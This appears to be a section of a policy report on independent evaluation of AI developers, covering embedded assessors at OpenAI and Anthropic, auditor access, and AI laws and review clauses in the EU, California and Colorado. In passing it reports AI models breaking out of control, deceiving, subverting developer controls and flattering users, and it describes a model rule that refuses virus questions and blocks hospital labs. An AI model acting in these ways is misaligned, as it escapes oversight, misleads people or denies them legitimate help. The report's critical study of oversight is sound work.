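OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest terms. Transluce, a nonprofit, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. Transluce says its access is not employee-like.

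| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | About that of the company's risk assessment teams | A handful of models, selected internal tests, many transcripts |
| More access on request | Customer data, privileged documents and architecture stay closed | OpenAI decides, and Transluce reports what it refused |
| Payment | None | None, though OpenAI covers computing costs |
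| Redaction | Narrowly defined, and METR can contest it publicly | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | No veto | No results on models used only inside OpenAI |

OpenAI also approves which Transluce staff may take part. Transluce can appeal to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report. This is a useful protection, since at least one body above the company's managers will see everything. But the ban on publishing about internal models is a serious weakness, because an unreleased model was among those that broke out in July.

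Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six people will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert their developer's controls. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a critical commentary by the blogger thezvi, gives further terms. OpenAI may redact evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish information based on a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

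The other two assessors have narrower jobs. METR will look for misbehaviour in a single large training run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi compares the work to ordinary contracting. He also mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. An evaluator that its client might buy has an extreme form of the conflict of interest that an ownership rule should prevent.

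Critics objected most to the limits on assessors' conversations with employees. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, noted that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes similar criticisms and discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing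 OpenAI.

OpenAI has also influenced the questions that outside assessors ask. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the company published four areas and seven principles for assessors, including time to fix problems before publication. Delaying publication makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but much less sense for a finding that the company broke a promise.

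Even so, the new terms, which allow four months, improve on those for the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Goyal and colleagues recount that three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. The researchers had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a person's.

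### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator learns a lot from employees, who know which records to ask for. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had been closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), its research leaders wrote that there had been a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the three had disclosed, but did not say what it was. They also wrote that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that the company has never dismissed anyone for doing so.

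The three researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says he heard that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes both men, along with Wang's warning that the remaining staff will be afraid to speak. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three also said in their letter that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

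Outsiders can't tell from the published evidence whether the dismissal was for leaking secrets or for candour. A company has to be able to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, and it may have legal reasons not to describe the leak. But a company that wanted to punish candour could also say it had dismissed someone for leaking and give no details.

Whoever is right, it is now safer for OpenAI engineers to tell the next evaluator as little as possible. They know that three colleagues lost their jobs after working with METR and that one of them says he never learned which conversation was the problem. Clear written rules on what staff may tell evaluators would help, as would a guarantee that nobody loses their job for following them. Koivula and Tlaie recommend a protected channel through which assessors can report interference, with sanctions for companies that retaliate. That channel would need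 to cover employees as well.

### How much access is enough

Companies have good reasons to limit evaluators' access. METR, an outside evaluator, disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. So it helps to know which kinds of access an evaluator needs.

Goyal and colleagues tested this by training small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors on three tasks. They varied how much of a model's internals each probe could access, how many queries it could make, and how large it was, which represented the auditor's computing power.

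- Estimate how differently a model treats two groups. Here more questions and more computing power mattered most, and seeing inside the model added less.
- Detect a developer who answers an auditor's question with the model's response to some other input. Access to the inside of the model was decisive.
- Detect lies by large language models. One step inside the model gave most of the benefit. For kinds of lies that the probe hadn't trained on, still deeper access didn't always help.

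The first two tasks used small classifiers trained for the purpose, so these effects may be larger or smaller in frontier models. A better audit method could also get better results with less access or data. But the pattern suggests that an evaluator should negotiate for access to a model's internals to find out whether it hides its intentions, and for a lot of data about different groups of people to find out how a rule affects them.

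The embedded evaluators mostly have the first kind of access. METR can see nearly everything at Anthropic except customer data, which would contain most of the evidence on social effects. Withholding that data protects users' privacy, but it also prevents the outsiders with the most access in the industry from studying how Claude affects the people who talk to it.

### What the law will require

Current requirements don't fill that gap. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and the White House accord requires companies to hire auditors by December 31, but both sets of audits cover safety practices rather than social effects. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord. Developers also need an independent assessment in some cases under the EU's code of practice, as Koivula and Tlaie note, but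 these assessments again concern a model's risks.

In Illinois and under the accord, the developer hires its own auditor, as plants did under the old system in Gujarat. AI developers are more visible than chemical plants, and an auditor with a reputation to protect may behave better than an unknown one. But Enron's auditor also had a reputation to protect, and it still approved misleading accounts.

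Congress is considering stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the three main bills, none of which had become law by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. It comes closest of the three to Gujarat's reform because companies could no longer choose who examines them.

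A government evaluator would resemble a bank examiner, who may work in a bank's offices for years without needing the bank's invitation. Anthropic has compared METR's team to such examiners, but the team is at Anthropic by invitation.

As Transformer describes them, all three bills concern what models can do and how companies control them. None would require an evaluator to find out whether fewer people come to harm. The New York City law that requires a study of how hiring software affects employees is a rare exception. Lawsuits can also bring out evidence, because a court can order a company to hand over documents that no invited evaluator would see. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. But lawyers will look for evidence of fault in particular cases, which is a poor basis for estimating a rule's effect.

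### Research by permission

Social media companies have already tried opening their data to outsiders studying social effects. Before the 2020 US election, Meta agreed to work with 17 outside academics on how Facebook and Instagram affect politics. The terms were good on paper. Meta covered the costs but didn't pay the academics, who registered their plans in advance and had the final word on the papers. Meta could object only on legal or privacy grounds.

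*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that gave a random group of consenting users a chronological feed for three months, while the others kept the usual algorithmic feed. Users with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms and saw more content from untrustworthy sources, but the change had no detectable effect on how polarised they were.

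The project invited Michael Wagner, a professor, to observe its work. He judged the research rigorous but advised against using it as a model. In *Independence by permission* (2023), he explained that Meta's staff had handled the raw data and shaped the agenda. The academics could ask for anything they knew about, but they didn't always know what existed.

Bagchi and colleagues (2024) later challenged the experiment in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* They pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to its algorithm around the election, some of which reduced the spread of unreliable news. The experiment had therefore compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of the algorithm. The comparison was fair for those months, but a reader could easily have mistaken it for a test of Facebook's ordinary feed. Random assignment, advance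 registration and control over the text had all worked as intended, but the academics could not use them to find out what the comparison group was seeing.

The EU has since tried to give researchers a right to platform data, so that they don't need the platform's permission. Under its Digital Services Act, researchers who want to study the risks of very large platforms can apply to a national regulator, which decides whether they qualify and can require the platform to provide the data. But researchers still depend on the platform to describe what data it has.

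### A study that the public commissioned

Australia avoided much of this dependence when it banned children under 16 from holding social media accounts, a law that took effect on December 10, 2025. The online safety regulator, eSafety, commissioned an evaluation with Stanford University's Social Media Lab and a group of academic advisers. The evaluation follows over 4,000 children and their families for at least two years.

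Taxpayers pay for the evaluation. Because the evaluators recruit the families themselves, no platform can refuse them data, choose their questions or redact their report. They can also ask about things no company's records contain, such as sleep, friendships and whether a child has moved to an app the ban doesn't cover.

The arrangement has weaknesses. eSafety enforces the ban it is evaluating, so its reputation depends partly on the findings, and the academic partners are the main safeguard against bias. Children who still have forbidden accounts may not admit it. The ban also covers the whole country at once, so the evaluators need to find a comparison group. They could use similar children in other countries, or compare children just under 16 with those who have just turned 16, but the second comparison would miss any changes in habits that younger children and their friends make together.

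A US state could do the same for a rule on companion chatbots. It would have to pay a university to recruit users before the rule took effect, when legislators would have no results to show for the spending.

### Who should pay

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund for assessing general-purpose AI. Each leading company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on such AI, or roughly $10–50 million by their estimate. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, so no assessor would depend on the company it examines for income. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, partly to avoid antitrust trouble when competitors pool money. Assessors would rotate between companies after a set period.

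The companies can afford it. Anthropic's planned $1 billion over five years is $200 million a year, four times the top of that range. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, should start the fund. But because contributions would be voluntary, a company that disliked a report could stop paying.

A compulsory levy would solve that problem. After Enron, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies and funded it with fees that those companies can't refuse. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, but inspectors they don't pay directly check the work, much as the engineers did in Gujarat. A government may capture the fund instead, by appointing friendly assessors or cutting the fee when an industry complains. Fixing the fee in law and staggering the board members' terms would make this harder, though not impossible.

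Donations are the main alternative today. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, more than any one company would pay in a year under Koivula and Tlaie's proposal. Donations can't easily replace a public system, because donors can lose interest and some of the largest donors to AI safety have also invested in AI companies.

The US came close to adopting random assignment in credit rating, another market with few firms. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and three agencies dominated. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a board assign the agencies instead. Opponents argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to do it well, and that investors would treat the assigned ratings as official. The final law only ordered a study, and regulators never introduced the system.

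Gujarat offers a way to address the first objection. Auditors there had guaranteed fees, but their measurements were also repeated as a check, and they were later paid for accuracy. For AI, a fund could keep a short list of qualified evaluators for each subject and pick one at random. With only two on a list, the random choice would add little, but it would still stop a company from dropping an evaluator after a bad report.

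Evaluating several companies together also reduces any one company's influence over the evaluation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a single assessment of several developers, which METR plans to repeat at intervals rather than when a company releases a model. Each developer still approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose.

Whoever controls the money will also decide what gets studied. The evaluators ready to bid today mostly test models, so a fund that paid for the best proposals would probably produce many more model tests and hardly any studies like Australia's. A legislature that wants to know a rule's social effects should set aside part of the levy to study them and open that money to epidemiologists, economists and others who have never worked on AI.

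## Changing the rule in the light of the findings

An evaluation reduces harm only if someone with the power to change the rule acts on it. Pound's programme relied on lawmakers to do so out of goodwill. Legislatures and courts have since developed several ways to push lawmakers to revisit a rule, which differ most in what happens if nobody acts.

### Legal devices for revisiting a rule

A review clause requires an official body to report on a law by a set date. If nobody acts on the report, the law stays as it is, so companies can plan around it. Legislators who disagree about a law can still agree to review it later. Delay is a problem for AI rules, however. If collecting data took three years, writing the report one and legislating two, a rule would change six years after it took effect, long after developers had retired the models it was meant for.

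A law with an expiry date, or sunset clause, lapses unless the legislature renews it. Congress set a ten-year limit when it banned many semi-automatic "assault weapons" in 1994, and it ordered a study of the ban's effects. In 2004 the criminologist Christopher Koper concluded that renewing the ban would have small effects at best, perhaps too small to measure reliably. He added that any effects would come slowly, because the ban exempted millions of weapons and magazines that people already owned. Congress let the ban lapse that September.

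An expiry date forces legislators to pay attention to a rule, which is useful when technology moves fast, but it also makes weak evidence count against the rule. Suppose a state passes 20 AI rules, ten of which work, and a study has a 40% chance of detecting a rule that works. If the state renews only rules with proven effects, it loses about six of the ten good ones. If the rules had no expiry date and the state repealed only those proven useless, it would keep nearly all the good ones and probably most of the useless ones too. Expiry dates are particularly unsuitable for rules against catastrophes, because those rules might need 60 years to show an effect. A developer who expects a rule to lapse in two years may also do the minimum until then.

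A legislature can instead try a law in some places first, which gives evaluators a comparison group. France's constitution has allowed this since 2003, but French politicians have not always waited for the results. In 2007, in about a third of départements, the government began a planned three-year trial of a benefit that topped up low wages. Parliament extended the benefit to the whole country in December 2008, before the three years were over. Local trials could work for rules on hiring software or companion chatbots, but they would work badly for rules on frontier models, which developers offer almost everywhere at once.

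The EU AI Act provides for "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test new AI systems under official supervision before selling them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires every member state to have at least one running by August 2027. A sandbox can show officials that a duty is unclear or unworkable, but not that the law reduces harm, because it tests products and has no comparison group without the rule.

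Skladany's *Adaptive AI Laws* proposes laws that tighten automatically. Legislators would decide now what happens if AI turns out to harm children's education, or if models reach a certain score on a test. Developers would know the consequences in advance, and the rule could change without a new vote. The US has done something like this with unemployment benefits since 1970, adding weeks of benefits when a state's unemployment rate passes a set level. That works because government agencies calculate the rate and no single employer can move it much.

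Nobody publishes a comparable figure for harm from AI. A trigger based on harm to schoolchildren would reduce a difficult causal estimate to one yes-or-no decision, and a lot of money would depend on it. A test score is quicker to read, but developers run most of the tests and could keep a model's score just below the threshold.

In Germany, lawmakers can have a duty to revisit a law even if it has no review clause. The Federal Constitutional Court held in 1978, in a case about a nuclear reactor at Kalkar, that parliament may have to reconsider a decision when new developments undermine the basis for it. In a 1993 ruling on abortion, the court required the legislature to observe the effects of its law and make sure that officials collected reliable statistics. Citizens can go to court if lawmakers neglect this duty, but the court gives parliament a lot of discretion. Residents near Düsseldorf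 airport lost a case about aircraft noise in 1981 because the court found no evident failure by parliament to improve their protection. Such cases also take years, and Germany can't amend the EU's AI rules on its own.

### Whether reviews change laws

The best evidence comes from the European Commission, which has evaluated hundreds of EU laws. *Ex-post review of EU legislation* (European Court of Auditors, 2018) examined four Commission departments. Of the 34 laws these departments had initiated and the EU adopted between mid-2014 and 2016, 32 had a review clause. Many clauses were unclear because EU institutions had no shared definition of a "review" or a "report on the application" of a law. In a larger sample, 73 of 102 laws required member states to monitor what happened, and many of the reviews reported poor data.

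The auditors found that the Commission always sent its reports to Parliament and the Council, which seldom responded to the Commission directly. The Commission did not always use the reports when it prepared new proposals. Even so, the auditors rated this system above those of most member states. Background research for the audit covered 32 countries and found clear responsibilities and guidelines for such reviews in only 14.

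Review clauses seem to get reviews done. Mastenbroek, van Voorst and Meuwese (2016), in *Closing the regulatory cycle*, found that the European Commission evaluated its laws unevenly, and mainly when a law required it to. They also saw much room to improve its methods. Getting anyone to use the results is harder. In one sample of 220 evaluations, the European Parliament had used only 34 to try to steer the Commission.

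Poor quality can't fully explain why some evaluations go unused. In *The (non-)use of ex post legislative evaluations by the European Commission*, van Voorst and Zwaan chose three evaluations from a set of 313 and conducted 19 interviews, mainly with officials, politicians, consultants and interest groups. All three evaluations were technically good, but the Commission had used them to different degrees. It had followed all the main recommendations on seeds and plants and most of those on consumer protection. It had proposed nothing on animal welfare, although the evaluation recommended new legislation.

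Van Voorst and Zwaan had expected political opposition to explain the difference, but the Commission had sometimes adopted recommendations that powerful groups opposed. The animal welfare recommendations failed because the issue was a low priority for the Commission's leaders, who then wanted to propose fewer laws. A good evaluation can also influence a proposal without changing the law, as happened with the seed proposal, which Parliament overwhelmingly rejected in 2014.

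Three cases can't show how often each outcome occurs. They do suggest that evaluations of AI rules are more likely than most to lead to changes in the rule, because few subjects are higher on the political agenda. But the EU is again trying to simplify its laws, so findings that support a lighter rule may be more likely to be acted on than findings that support a stricter one.

### The EU AI Act's review dates

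Article 112 of the AI Act requires the Commission to review the Act on several dates. The July 2026 amendments left that article alone but postponed many of the rules it covers. Duties for most high-risk uses, such as hiring software, moved from August 2026 to December 2027. Duties for AI in products such as toys and lifts moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the evaluators this much experience to work with:

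| Report due | Subject | Hiring and similar uses: time under the rules | Toys, lifts and similar products: time under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2028, then every four years | High-risk areas, transparency duties, supervision | 8 months | None |
| 2 August 2029, then every four years | The Act as a whole | 20 months | 12 months |
| 2 August 2031 | Enforcement | 44 months | 36 months |

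The Commission's guidelines say that an evaluation normally needs at least three full years of data. Under the old dates, the 2029 review would have had exactly three years of data on hiring software. Parliament and the Council delayed the start of the rules by 16 months but didn't move the review. The review will therefore have less than 20 months of data, because the Commission must stop collecting it some time before it reports. The next review of the whole Act, in 2033, will be the first with enough data.

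The 2029 review could have more data on general-purpose models, up to four years' worth, because their developers' duties began in August 2025. However, developers of models already on the market at that date have until August 2027 to comply.

Article 112 of the EU AI Act does not explicitly require an estimate of how much harm the Act prevented. The 2028 report must pay specific attention to the resources of national authorities, the fines they impose, technical standards, and the number of companies entering the market. The 2029 report could go further, since the Commission's definition of an evaluation includes judging a law's effectiveness. Member states must give the Commission information when it asks. The article doesn't require an outside evaluator, even though the Commission proposed the Act, helps to enforce it through the AI Office, and will also evaluate that office.

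Each year the Commission must also assess whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. The first assessment was the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), dated May 20. The Commission consulted member states, received 547 responses from companies, organisations and individuals, and examined 3,791 incidents in the OECD's database, which come mostly from news reports. Because the entries were short, the Commission gave only rough proportions. Almost half of the incidents fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, and about 30% deserved closer study. The newest incident was from May 2025, almost a year before the report appeared.

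Most member states replied that it was too early to change anything. The Commission largely agreed and marked companion chatbots, among other things, for further monitoring. But it identified one likely gap in the Act, which did not ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

Seven weeks later the EU adopted a ban that applies from December 2, 2026. The review may have added support for the ban, but it probably didn't start the process. Comments collected by the Council of the EU (2026) show that governments were already discussing a Spanish proposal for a new ban in February. In the preamble to the amendments, Parliament and the Council mention the duty to keep the list under review, and then justify the ban by the spread of "nudification" apps.

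The Commission can add a use to the high-risk list itself if the use falls within an existing area and poses a comparable risk, unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either extends the period. Changing the list of bans is slower because it takes full legislation. This division is sensible for a fast-changing technology, since a mistaken ban removes a product altogether, which is worse than the extra duties created by a mistaken addition to the high-risk list.

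### California's yearly reviews

SB 53 provides for yearly reviews that start much sooner. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consult academics, industry and others, and consider whether a company could tell before training a model that the law will apply and whether outsiders could verify this. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, a page in its register of official reports, lists no report filed yet.

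A yearly review makes sense for a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, which could soon cover too many models or miss dangerous ones that need less computing power. The department doesn't need data on what the law has achieved to do this work, so the lack of data won't delay it. But the three definitions it reviews don't include "critical safety incident", which caused trouble in 2026 when it left out the Hugging Face breach, so even a perfect review could miss the law's most obvious fault.

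The attorney general must also report each year from 2027, giving anonymised totals of what AI company employees have disclosed under the law's whistleblower protections. The legislature will then have these totals, the emergency office's summary of incidents and the department's recommended definitions. None of the three bodies supplying them has to estimate the law's effects, and only the legislature can change the text. It could fix much of this by adding the incident definition to the department's list and paying a university to study what developers do differently because of the law.

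### Colorado's replaced law

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act before anyone could observe the law's effects. The Act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to guard against discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Lawmakers postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, the Act then faced a federal lawsuit, and the attorney general said he would not enforce it that summer while the state prepared a new law. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14. Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) notes that the 2024 Act will never take effect.

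The new law is narrower. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that it drops mandatory impact assessments and the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the law instead requires transparency, documentation and certain consumer rights when software materially influences an important decision. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it.

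Forecasts and political pressure drove Colorado to repeal and replace its AI Act. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to worries about overregulation, which led to a bipartisan committee whose report recommended the new approach. It connects those worries to the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the EU's decision to delay its own. Technology companies had also warned that firms would avoid Colorado, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*.

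The forecasts may have been right, and correcting a bad law before it starts is cheaper than correcting it afterwards. But the costs of a rule show up early, in lawyers' bills and companies' warnings, while any benefits come only once it applies. Legislators who revise a rule before its start date therefore hear mostly about costs and are likely to loosen it. This happened in the EU, where Parliament and the Council justified the delay by saying the compliance burden was heavier than they had expected.

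Colorado would have some evidence if it had phased in the duty, for example by applying it to large lenders a year before smaller ones. Nobody can now learn whether the duty would have reduced discrimination. An evaluator can still check part of the forecast by comparing how many technology firms left or avoided Colorado between 2024 and 2026 with the numbers in similar states. The state also has until the end of December to record a baseline for the new law, such as how often lenders' software rejects applicants from different groups.

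### How a developer should revise its own rules

A developer can change its framework or constitution in an afternoon, so it has nearly the opposite problem from a legislature. The danger is that it will run a study, see the result, and then decide what the result means. It can prevent this by publishing beforehand which findings would change the rule. Suppose a developer adds an instruction to its constitution that the chatbot should encourage lonely users to see friends, and plans a randomised trial. It could commit to the following:

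- keep the instruction if the trial shows a clear benefit;
- remove it if the trial rules out any benefit large enough to matter;
- run a larger trial if the result is compatible with both.

Without the last option, the company could do whatever it already preferred after an inconclusive result. Frameworks can have similar triggers. For example, a developer could promise to rewrite its containment rules within 30 days if a model gets out of a sandbox, and to publish the new text.

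It should also list every change. California requires a developer to justify material changes to its framework, and companies that sign the EU's code of practice must send each update to the AI Office. As Zhu argues, readers need a list to see what changed, because a justification only explains why, and developers did not fully identify 64% of material changes in their own accounts. Readers also need the old versions. Anthropic publishes an itemised changelog for its Frontier Compliance Framework, which went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but it has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so nobody can check the changelog against them.

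The published reasons should connect each change to the finding that prompted it. If the developer changed the rule for another reason, such as because it cost too much or a competitor was catching up, the developer should say that. Readers can then tell whether the rule was changed because it failed or because it had become inconvenient.

### Quick correction and firm commitments

Speed matters most when a rule is causing harm. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and withdrew it within days. Holding a three-month consultation first would have helped nobody. Constitutions often need to be changed this quickly, since a fault can affect millions of conversations.

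A safety framework is different, because it has to hold when the developer would rather drop it. A promise to delay a dangerous model matters most when the model is ready, a rival is about to release and investors are waiting. If the developer can rewrite the promise then, outsiders have little reason to rely on it. But a commitment that never changes can also do harm, for example by making people spend time on a test that no longer detects anything when they could be designing a better one.

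The two needs conflict less if tightening and loosening follow different procedures. A developer could tighten its framework at once, but apply a looser rule only to models whose training begins after it has published the change. The US Constitution similarly delays changes to congressional pay until after the next election, so members can't immediately benefit from their own vote. The delay would remove most of a developer's temptation to loosen a threshold because a particular model had just crossed it.

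The hardest case is changing a rule because of competition. OpenAI reserved the right in its 2025 framework to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Stating this in advance is better than improvising, and a company that holds back alone may achieve nothing except losing customers to a less careful one. But if every developer has such a clause, one reckless release could lead them all to loosen their frameworks at once. Skladany's objection that voluntary commitments carry no penalties and don't bind every company applies here. A law could hold all developers to the same threshold, so that none would need an exception for what the others do.

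Delaying a change until the next model would sometimes keep a bad rule in force. Suppose a framework makes a model refuse questions about viruses, and hospital laboratories find that they can't use it during an outbreak. People could die before the next model is released. The developer could let an outside body, named in advance and with no profit to make from the release, approve an immediate exception and publish the reasons. People who would profit from the release then couldn't grant the exception themselves.
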